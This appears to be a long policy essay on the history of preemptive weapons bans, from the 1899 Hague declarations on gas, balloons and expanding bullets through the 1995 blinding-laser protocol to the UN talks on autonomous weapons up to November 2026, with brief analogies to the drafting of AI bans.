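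The First World War supplied some of the facts Mahan wanted. The Trench, a blog on chemical weapons, gives the official British count of 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom at most 6,062 (3.3%) died. A 1935 American article claimed that 24% of US soldiers hit by bullets or shrapnel died, against 2% of gas casualties. Advocates of chemical warfare used such figures to argue that Mahan's guess had been right, but these death rates leave out lasting damage to lungs and eyes. When the governments that had fought the war voted again in 1925, now with experience of gas, they banned it again in wider terms.

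Mahan's advice also assumed that diplomats could meet after the weapon had appeared and before armies relied on it. Scott thought a third Hague conference should have met in 1915. That was the year of the first large gas attack, and by then most of the states that would have attended were at war with one another. Mahan's colleague William Crozier, an army ordnance captain, had warned during the debate on bullets that a crueller design might come into use "when there will not be a Conference ready to forbid it".

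### Chlorine at Ypres

Mahan opposed the declaration that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The parties agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". German forces got around this wording in two ways within the first nine months of the First World War.

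In October 1914, at Neuve Chapelle in France, German artillery fired shells that held shrapnel balls packed in an irritant powder. The shells also scattered shrapnel, so spreading the irritant was not their sole object. The soldiers under fire barely noticed the powder. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders dug into their trenches, and the wind carried about 150 tonnes of chlorine over French and Algerian soldiers. Defenders of the attack argued that the declaration did not apply because a cylinder in a trench is not a projectile. They also accused France of using gas munitions first, since French troops had fired tear-gas grenades in 1914.

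The drafters wrote "projectiles" because they imagined gas arriving in one. A press report of Mahan's refusal, held by Utah Digital Newspapers, quotes a chemist describing his design for a glass shell encased in oak and brittle steel and filled with liquefied gas. At The Hague, the Dutch general den Beer Poortugael warned that armies might soon drop containers of poisonous or sleep-inducing gas on troops from balloons. Both men were right that chemistry would produce a gas weapon, but they did not foresee that the first effective version would use pipes and a steady wind instead of a gun or aircraft.

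This is the best evidence from 1899 for the claim that early definitions miss their target, although Mahan never made that argument and Crozier made it only about bullets. The majority wanted to ban bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, such as those whose hard jacket left part of the core uncovered or had cuts in it. Crozier told the conference that an engineer could avoid every forbidden detail by designing a bullet that turned end over end in the body, and he proposed to ban any bullet that did more than put a man out of action. Other delegates replied that his wording was too vague and would leave little of the ban. The conference never voted on his amendment. Drafters of AI bans face the same choice between naming a specific act, such as copying weights to another machine, and forbidding a loosely defined result.

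The cylinder defence was legally weaker than it sounds. The Hague Regulations on land warfare, adopted at the same conference, already prohibited poison and any material that caused unnecessary suffering. A Red Cross note reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* treats the gas declaration as an application of those older rules to one weapon. By that reading, the chlorine was illegal whether or not it came out of a shell. But the specific ban may have made the general rules easier to evade, since a lawyer could ask why states banned gas shells if the ban on poison already covered gas.

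The rule might have failed even with better wording. From 1916 both sides fired shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration clearly prohibited, and each could call its own shells a reprisal. The declaration also stopped binding anyone in a war once a state that had not joined it entered the fighting, as the United States did in April 1917. States that broke the rule where it was clear might also have broken a wider one, so the attack at Ypres is not proof that the word "projectiles" caused the failure.

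The ban on expanding bullets survived total war, though. It was as narrow as the ban on gas shells, and Crozier had publicly explained how to get round it. The armies on the Western Front still kept to fully jacketed rifle bullets, although each side accused the other of cheating. Jacketed bullets worked well enough for them, whereas gas seemed to offer a way through the trenches. How useful commanders thought a banned weapon would be probably mattered at least as much as how the ban was worded.

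### The wider wording of 1925

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It covers cylinders, shells, sprays and mines because the text does not mention how the gas is delivered. It also drops the sole-object test, so adding shrapnel to a gas shell does not get around the ban. The drafters extended the ban to bacteriological warfare, which no army had yet tried on a large scale, although Mahan had objected to this kind of early ban.

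The Protocol's broad terms led governments to argue for decades over whether "other gases" included tear gas. The French version, which refers to "similar" gases, did not settle the matter. The Protocol bans only the use of gas, so states could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. The later Chemical Weapons Convention banned all three.

Italy was a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol when its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936. The protocol had closed the loophole that Germany's defenders cited after Ypres, so Italy claimed instead that it was retaliating for Ethiopian atrocities.

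### The five-year ban on bombing from balloons

Crozier also shaped the balloon declaration. A subcommittee had voted to ban bombing from balloons permanently, but he had the question reopened in the full committee, which agreed unanimously to limit the ban to five years. In his report to the American commission, which Holls prints, he argued that balloons "as they now exist" could not bomb accurately, so their bombs might hit people who had nothing to do with the fighting, with no practical advantage to the attacker. The limit preserved "liberty of action" in case inventors changed those circumstances. General Mounier of France agreed, because he thought better balloons might become a practical and lawful weapon.

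Historians have disagreed about whether Crozier wanted a permanent ban. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), an article by an American military lawyer, notes that one commentary on the conferences credits him with trying hard to make the ban permanent, while a study of air bombardment ranks the Americans among the most active opponents of a permanent ban. Crozier's own report supports the second account.

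His case for the time limit was stronger than Mahan's case against any ban, because it allowed for the same uncertainty about the future while still banning the weapon. The delegates knew what balloons could do in 1899 but admitted that they did not know what balloons would be able to do in 1905. Their declaration also covered new forms of the weapon better than the gas declaration did. The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1)* prohibits launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which a fair reader would extend to airships and probably to aeroplanes.

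According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* took effect on 4 September 1900 and expired on 4 September 1905. China ratified it in November 1904, less than ten months before it expired. While the ban was in force, the Wright brothers flew, and the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont offered his airships to the French government for military purposes. In 1903, when France was still bound by the ban, *Military Balloons*, a newspaper article in the Papers Past archive, reported an interview in which the French jurist Paul Fauchille maintained that balloons had the right to drop projectiles as long as they spared neutrals.

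Nobody renewed the balloon ban when it ran out. In October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, the United States asked other governments about holding a second conference, in a note that Scott also reprints. The note listed three broad questions left over from 1899, all about neutral states or naval warfare, and the balloon ban was not among them. The conference opened in June 1907, almost two years after the ban had lapsed.

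At the 1907 Hague conference, Belgium proposed renewing the ban on balloon bombing. *The Peace Convention*, a press report of August 1907 in Papers Past, gives the committee vote as thirty in favour and five against, with nine abstentions. France and Russia voted against, and Germany would agree only if everyone did. Russia had proposed the original ban, but by 1907 it was rapidly expanding its airship programme, according to the Lieber Institute article, and France was the leading air power. Britain and the United States, which favoured renewal, had hardly any military aircraft.

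Of the 44 states, 27 adopted the new declaration of 1907, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. The 27 replaced the fixed term with a period "extending to the close of the Third Peace Conference", which they expected within about eight years. The First World War prevented that conference, and it has never taken place. The temporary ban therefore never expired, but it bound few of the states that were building air forces.

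France suggested a different kind of rule, one that limited what an attacker could hit and left the choice of machine open. The Hague Regulations already forbade attacks on undefended towns, and at French urging the conference added the words "by any means whatsoever". This rule also had a gap, because an army could claim that almost any city with troops or guns in it was defended.

On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti threw small grenades from his aeroplane at Ottoman camps. The 1899 ban had lapsed six years earlier, and Italy had not signed the 1907 declaration that succeeded it. German airships bombed Liège in 1914 and London in 1915. The 1907 declaration did not bind Britain in the First World War because, like the gas declaration, it stopped applying once a state outside the treaty joined the war. In May 1942 the US War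 Department told its forces that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

The declaration may still have some legal effect, since the United States and China are both parties and neither has formally withdrawn. It failed to restrain the use of aeroplanes, but it could now hinder the use of balloons. Since 2025 Ukraine has used cheap balloons with satellite positioning and explosives, which has made the weapon useful for the first time, and the Lieber Institute article advises the United States to withdraw so that it can copy the idea.

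### The case for and against sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless the parties renew it. Its most obvious benefit at The Hague was getting states to agree. *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, an article written about twenty years later, lists the undeveloped state of aviation among the reasons states expressly gave for accepting the ban. French, British and Romanian delegates had opposed or doubted a permanent ban, so without the five-year limit there may have been no ban.

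The clause also limited the harm if the ban proved mistaken. If aircraft had quickly become accurate enough to hit a fort and spare the town beside it, a permanent ban would have pushed armies towards artillery that did more harm to civilians. States would have had to negotiate to lift a permanent ban, whereas under Crozier's limit they only had to wait for it to expire.

The drawback of a sunset clause is that the ban lapses automatically, while renewing it requires agreement from states whose interests have changed. Crozier expected governments to know more in five years, and they did. France learned what airships could do, but it also acquired airships that it did not want to give up. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, since a sunset clause reopens the question just when the states with the most at stake have the strongest reason to refuse.

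The balloon ban made this worse because it covered only the dropping of bombs, so France and Russia could build airships throughout its term without violating it. A ban on developing the technology would have slowed the investment, but then the delegates of 1907 would have known little more than those of 1899, and the argument about ignorance could have started again.

A permanent ban on balloon bombing might not have lasted much longer. France or Russia could have withdrawn in 1907, but they would have had to do it openly and give the other parties a year's notice. The gas declaration, adopted on the same day without an expiry date, suggests that a permanent ban has some value even when it is broken. It did not keep chlorine off the battlefield, but it was still in force in 1914, so Germany had to defend its conduct at Ypres against a written rule. Montenegro formally took on the declaration's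 obligations as recently as 2007, according to Treaty Database.

Crozier's five-year limit had little to do with his reasons for the ban. He objected to bombs that fell on people unconnected with the fighting, and German airships were still dropping such bombs on London in 1915, ten years after the ban expired. An end date tied to proof that aircraft could hit their targets would have suited his argument better. So would a rule that stayed in force until a scheduled meeting changed it, the approach taken in the 1987 ozone treaty.

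## Blinding laser weapons: a ban agreed before deployment

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned lasers built to blind soldiers permanently. Engineers had made prototypes, but no army had yet put such a laser into general service. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof called this by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, but argued that campaigners should not expect to repeat it.

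A strong laser can destroy sight instantly. Watts (2015), a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, describes in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* how the beam can boil the water in eye tissue or set off a small explosion inside the eye. There is no cure for the damage. But by the 1990s armies also relied on lasers to measure the distance to targets and mark them for guided weapons, so negotiators had to ban one use of a technology their own forces needed.

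### Twenty-two years from proposal to ban

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, a report in the trade magazine Laser Focus World. Other states rejected the idea during the talks that led to the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That treaty consists of general provisions and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapons, and its parties can add protocols as new weapons appear.

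In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland tried again at an international Red Cross conference. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the campaign, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states with an interest in the weapon opposed the proposal, and that most of the rest barely discussed it because they thought such lasers were science fiction. Sweden then raised the matter at two sessions of the UN General Assembly and met the same indifference.

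The ICRC responded by holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, with weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers among them. The experts studied how the lasers worked and what they did to the eye. They also compared blindness with other battle injuries, because governments that opposed any rule had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, in April 1991, the experts still disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding by laser, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule.

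Few governments thought the matter urgent. The parties to the 1980 convention arranged a review conference because they wanted to tighten its rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure kept open the possibility of a laser protocol. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and it gained the support of medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations of blind people. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, which mattered because the conference would probably decide by consensus.

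In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use. The US Army was at the time about to buy the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optical equipment, but Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites an army statement that it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Doswald-Beck thinks the two products helped the campaign because they ended many ministries' belief that such weapons were far off.

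In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, and in July 51 senators and members of Congress asked the Secretary of Defense to support a ban. The Pentagon reviewed its policy. On 31 August it approved a contract for 50 LCMS prototypes. The next day the Defense Secretary, William Perry, announced that his department prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations for a ban.

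The Vienna conference set aside four half-days for the subject. A small group of states settled the most disputed wording among themselves and presented it to the others as the only possible version. Many governments said they had wanted something stricter. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It took effect on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify it.

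The ban came before deployment, but by then the delegates knew a good deal about the weapon from medical studies, statistics on battle injuries and working prototypes. Alfred Thayer Mahan's 1899 complaint that delegates were voting in ignorance would have been much weaker in Vienna, though stronger in 1973, when Sweden made its first proposal.

### What the protocol bans and what it leaves legal

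The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The ICRC explains that unenhanced vision means the naked eye or an eye with corrective devices, so the ban also protects soldiers who wear glasses. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

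Several kinds of laser remain legal under this wording. Dazzlers, which American forces later used in Iraq, blind people only temporarily. Rangefinders and target designators can blind someone permanently, but nobody designs them to, and the protocol expressly excludes blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of lawful use. Armies may also use lasers designed to kill. Crootof calls the distinction between blinding and killing morally bizarre, though she thinks the politics explain it.

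The words "unenhanced vision" also leave out people looking through binoculars or a gunsight. Binoculars intensify a laser beam and focus it on the most sensitive part of the eye, so firing the LCMS at them would blind the person using them without damaging the binoculars. Perry's announcement had used the same phrase, and Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had chosen it so that every existing American laser weapon programme could continue. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports a possible example from the 1991 Gulf War, when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier in one eye. The ICRC described him as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. He was looking through a rangefinder, so the 1995 wording might not have protected him.

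The ICRC had proposed a much broader rule, that "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited" whatever the weapon. Several governments accepted a ban on blinding people with lasers but would not sign a rule that left the weapon unspecified. The delegates of 1899 had made a similar choice about expanding bullets.

The drafters of the 1995 protocol avoided the "sole object" test that had weakened the gas declaration of 1899, so a laser weapon designed to blind is banned even if it has a second function. But a weapon can escape the ban if its maker says it was not designed to blind. Human Rights Watch found that nearly every government that had spoken publicly, including the American and British governments, already said this about its own lasers.

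By July 2015 the protocol had 104 parties, according to Watts. Nearly a third of them had joined more than five years after it took effect, and Egypt, Iran and both Koreas were still not parties.

### Why it is easier to ban a weapon that few armies have

A weapon becomes entrenched when a government has paid for it, people have come to depend on it, commanders have planned around it and soldiers have shown that it works. The laser negotiations provide some evidence on each condition, and not all of it supports the usual account.

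A government that accepts a ban on a weapon it has paid for has to write off the money, and the officials who approved the spending have to explain the loss. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing for this class of weapon, but it had not fully fielded a single system. The LCMS contract of August 1995 was worth $16.8 million, about 6% of a planned $275 million programme to buy some 2,500 weapons. Cancelling a future purchase is easier than scrapping weapons already in service. The Pentagon also believed that the LCMS would remain legal under its new policy, so the case does not show a government accepting a large loss.

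Weapons in service also have defenders, such as the firms that make them and the soldiers who trust them. The conference banned lasers built to blind but left the lasers that armies already used almost unrestricted. The European Union, Japan, Italy, the Czech Republic and the United States insisted that a ban must not restrict the lasers their armies used for other purposes. France and Britain worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might be accused of doing it deliberately. Lasers built to blind had far fewer defenders, because a government could hardly argue for a weapon that it denied wanting.

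Once commanders include a weapon in their plans, giving it up means finding something to replace it. No army had reached that point with blinding lasers. The United States sent two kinds of laser weapon, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but used neither, and it later took the Stingrays apart. Human Rights Watch reported that disputes over the threat and a lack of central direction had held back the American programmes. But in 1995 the Marine Corps had a formal "validated requirement" for a laser weapon, an early step towards building units and tactics around one.

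Generals had no battlefield victories to cite in favour of blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch interviewed people closely involved in the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited military use. In a large tank battle, long-range guided weapons already did most of what a laser could do. To stop a sniper, the beam apparently had to line up exactly with his scope. Mahan had wanted delegates to wait until armies had tried a weapon, but by the time diplomats have learned from a war how much harm a weapon does, generals will also have learned how useful it is. The lack of combat experience was also a problem for the campaigners, who had few victims to point to and so used pictures of men blinded by gas in 1918.

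States also had almost no blinding lasers to destroy or count. When armies hold large stocks of a weapon, each government wants to know that the others have destroyed theirs before it gives up its own, which usually requires declarations and inspections. In Vienna, no state had a stock large enough to worry the others. Human Rights Watch asked for a verification scheme and a ban on production, but the parties adopted a short text with neither. However, this means a state can still legally build and store blinding lasers without inspection. Crootof's statement that no party has ever violated the ban therefore rests on the absence of known cases.

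The delegates had come to the conference mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which armies had already laid in enormous numbers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the delegates completed only the laser protocol. This is what the argument about entrenchment predicts, although deployment was not the only difference, because commanders also valued mines much more highly than lasers.

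### The argument over the precedent

In 2015 the parties to the same convention were discussing autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a paper for the delegates, urged them to ban these weapons in advance, as they had banned blinding lasers in 1995. It argued that the earlier ban had overcome objections that governments were raising again.

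One objection was that a ban would hold back useful technology. Governments had feared this in 1995 too, but Human Rights Watch pointed out that armies had kept developing laser guidance since then and that laser eye surgery had become routine. Another argument was that the weapons would spread. Experts at the ICRC meetings had predicted that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 to 30 years at most. The ICRC expected mass production to bring the price down to about that of an ordinary rifle, although each LCMS was going to cost between $85,000 and $100,000. Human Rights Watch thinks this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had such lasers.

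Human Rights Watch acknowledged two differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were one type of weapon, while autonomous weapons are a broad class. Autonomous weapons might also transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare". Human Rights Watch concluded that the second difference made a ban more urgent.

Crootof replied that the same difference made a ban less likely, because governments are reluctant to give up weapons that could transform warfare. Both points can be true, since Human Rights Watch was writing about whether states should agree to a ban and Crootof about whether they would. She combined her own historical study with Watts's to list twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, if a substitute does a similar job, if people already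 understand the weapon's effects, and if the prohibition is clear and narrow. Blinding lasers had many of these traits, but in her view only one, the involvement of campaign groups, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

Her example of a substitute for blinding lasers is the dazzler, which can often achieve the same military purpose. Dazzlers may be less harmless than this suggests, because some eye doctors and physicists told Human Rights Watch in 1995 that nobody could design a laser that would blind people only temporarily. But even without dazzlers, armies had other weapons they could use instead of blinding lasers. Watts notes that a laser, like a rifle, can hit only what the person firing it can see, so it gave armies no access to targets they could not already reach. He contrasts it with fire weapons, which can kill defenders inside bunkers and caves. States agreed only to restrict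 fire weapons, not ban them, despite the terrible burns they cause. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts applied the same analysis to autonomous weapons and thought a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future.

Human Rights Watch's own research supports Crootof and Watts on the most important point. Its 1995 report called the military value of blinding lasers very limited, partly to persuade governments that they would lose little by banning them. If the weapon was of little use, its absence from later wars is weaker evidence that the ban worked. But the US Army was planning to buy about 2,500 LCMS rifles and a Chinese company was advertising a laser for export, so at least two countries expected demand for such weapons. Human Rights Watch adds that stigma may have restrained even states that never joined the protocol, which is possible but hard to distinguish from lack of interest.

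The most useful lesson for the AI bans may be the drafters' choice of what to prohibit. They could not have banned lasers in general, so they banned a weapon that few governments would admit to wanting. Few governments would admit to wanting AI that installs itself on strangers' computers either, but governments and many companies want models that are good at installing software. A ban on any model able to copy itself would therefore be more like a ban on all lasers than a ban on blinding weapons.

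### Whether early bans succeed more often

One successful case does not show that early bans usually work. Watts surveyed weapons law from the medieval ban on crossbows to nuclear weapons. He found that states have been "somewhat tolerant" of rules on weapons they had not yet deployed, and that widely deployed weapons have resisted prohibition for long periods, although governments sometimes accept limits on their use. The table lists several of his examples alongside the Hague declarations.

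| Weapon and year of ban | In service at the time? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Not in general use | Armies largely kept to the ban |
| Gas shells, 1899 | No | Both sides broke it in the First World War |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Not as a practical weapon | It lapsed in 1905, and most leading air powers refused to renew it |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Yes, in the British army | Armies on the Western Front kept to jacketed bullets |
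| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes only | No known violation |
| Landmines, 1997 | Yes, widely | Most states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes, widely | Many states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not |

Two of the four early bans held. The later bans did about as well, since the one on expanding bullets held and the other two bind only the states that chose to join. Seven cases are too few to establish a success rate, and leaving some out can make early bans look more successful than they were. For example, when the laser protocol took effect, an ICRC press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) called it the first ban since 1868 to outlaw a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield. This description leaves out the two 1899 bans that failed.

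A larger sample would not solve the problem, because early bans are not a random selection. Governments mostly agree to them when they expect little from the weapon, as they did with gas shells in 1899 and lasers in 1995. If the weapon turns out to be useless, armies do not use it and the ban looks like a success. Very useful weapons tend to enter service before anyone negotiates a ban, so they count as deployed weapons. Early bans would therefore have a better record than later ones even if timing made no difference. Watts calls the link between non-deployment and successful regulation "tenuous". He points out that states are unlikely to develop or deploy a weapon that obviously breaks the law of war, so such a weapon may be missing from arsenals for the same reason it is easy to ban.

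A list of treaties also omits proposals that never became treaties, such as the ban on automatic muskets that failed in 1899. In 1994, the Swedish laser proposal would have counted as an early attempt that had failed repeatedly. Watts cites blinding lasers both among the new weapons whose early regulation states resisted and among the weapons that states agreed to ban before deployment.

Early bans are judged unfairly in one respect. The declaration on balloons counts as a failure because aircraft became extremely useful, but once they had, nobody could have persuaded the air powers to agree to any ban. A fair comparison would be between the early ban and whatever governments would have accepted ten years later, which in this case was probably no ban.

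Following the same government over time is more informative. Russia turned against its own ban on balloon bombing once it was building airships. Watts finds a similar pattern across countries, since the states that invested most in landmines and cluster munitions have especially resisted banning them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of investment, because airships had become more useful by 1907 as well as more numerous, and governments spend most on the weapons they value most. This hardly matters for someone planning a ban, because usefulness and investment tend to grow together and both make governments less willing to sign. Even a government that signs early may break its word if the weapon later becomes important, as the use of gas shells in the First World War showed.

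## Autonomous weapons: what happened while states called a treaty premature

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers, and eighteen years later they agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. The talks ran from 2014 to November 2026 without producing a treaty, while armies kept developing the technology.

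### Twelve years of talks

The convention now has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. These confirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. They did not define an autonomous weapon or specify how much control a person must keep.

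The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, could not agree to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the major military powers. The conference only extended the group's work. Two years later the parties instructed the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch mission in Geneva, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Governments that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, and the others could say that no negotiation had begun. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the elements in a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on.

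States that wanted to move faster turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its first resolution on the subject, in 2023, won 164 votes in committee, with Russia and India among the few against. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 votes for a 2025 resolution, and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2026 figure. Support hardly changed in three years, but the request became firmer. The 2025 resolution asked the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", and the ICRC describes the 2026 one as a call to negotiate.

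Support for negotiating grew quickly inside the convention. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. By the end of the March 2026 session, the number had passed 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) says that 66 of these states were parties to the convention, just over half of its membership.

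### The reasons for not negotiating

At the first expert meeting, in 2014, the American delegation said it was premature to decide where the discussions should lead. Russia argued more fully in a November 2017 paper for the expert group that the main problem was the lack of working examples. It accepted that states had sometimes banned weapons in advance, but thought autonomous weapons were a much broader and more complex class that was only roughly understood. Alfred Thayer Mahan had objected to the ban on gas shells on similar grounds in 1899. Austria, Brazil and Chile disagreed that a treaty was premature, and in 2018 they proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

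By 2026 the main argument against a treaty had changed. ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Unlike the claim that a treaty is premature, this argument gives a government no reason to reconsider one later. Some states had held both positions from the start. But Russia had complained in 2017 that there were no working examples of such weapons, and it still opposed a treaty after examples began to appear, which suggests that the lack of examples was not its main reason.

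Some states that wanted a treaty also objected to fixing a definition too early. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, reports in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that in 2025 Austria warned against accepting a "low-quality definition" for the sake of consensus, which it thought could damage discussion of the subject "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the talks needed, and could achieve, both quality and consensus.

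### The agreed text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told the United Nations committee preparing the review conference. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, had described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to ThePrint, the draft under discussion in March also proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a safeguard.

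The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, records how the chair reached agreement. He deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which they thought implied a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair also replaced "substantially", a word the Beijing statement on AI red lines depends on, with "material" because he found the original word unhelpfully ambiguous.

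Switzerland told the meeting that the draft was the minimum it needed to move forward. France could accept the draft, but reminded the others that it was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. In a working paper on an earlier draft, the ICRC (2026) had welcomed that draft's account of where states agreed but said that several critical elements were missing.

### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

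The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Other countries took a position in between, preferring a non-binding agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among them.

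Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Early on Saturday 21 November the parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

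Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was disappointing "but could have been much worse". At the conference, the United States had suggested taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, replied that states can negotiate a whole treaty within 15 months.

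### Weapons in use during the talks

"These are not weapons of the future," Brazil's delegate told the conference, saying they were already in use. The public evidence for this is weaker than his certainty suggests, because a wrecked drone rarely shows whether a person approved its last attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) also notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular strike.

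The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that retreating forces had been attacked in 2020 by drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which it said could attack without a data link to an operator. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) says a UN panel report that March gave the Geneva talks new urgency. But the panel described what the weapon could do and did not establish that one had chosen its own target in Libya or killed anyone. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack without an operator's command.

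Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* says that both sides in the war in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. "AI-assisted" often means that a pilot picks the target and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes Ukraine's ground robots as firmly under human control.

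Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had been used in "some select instances" but that widespread use had not begun, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This may be the most useful assessment of how common autonomous attacks are. The activists had an interest in making the problem sound as advanced as possible, so their caution is more credible than a general's would be. However, their assessment isn't based on any named incident that outsiders could check.

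The largest figures are for AI-enabled targeting systems, which generally propose targets for people to approve and so are not autonomous weapons under the group's definition. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian reported that Israel and the United States had used such systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, but gave no source for that number. It also cited investigative reports that American forces aim to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, one officer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and 17 officers sharing the work would have about a minute for each. Whether so brief a review counts as human control matters at least as much as whether a drone flew its last kilometre autonomously.

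### Whether waiting produced a better definition

People who defend the delay can argue that an early ban might have covered too much or too little. Warships have carried guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980, because a human crew may not react in time. Read literally, the wording of the 2025 draft describes these guns, so a total ban on weapons that fit it would have left sailors less safe. Other definitions were too narrow. Al Arabiya's 2021 report described fully autonomous weapons as having no human-operated "kill switch". A ban that used this definition would have missed a drone that picks its own targets while someone watches and can call it off.

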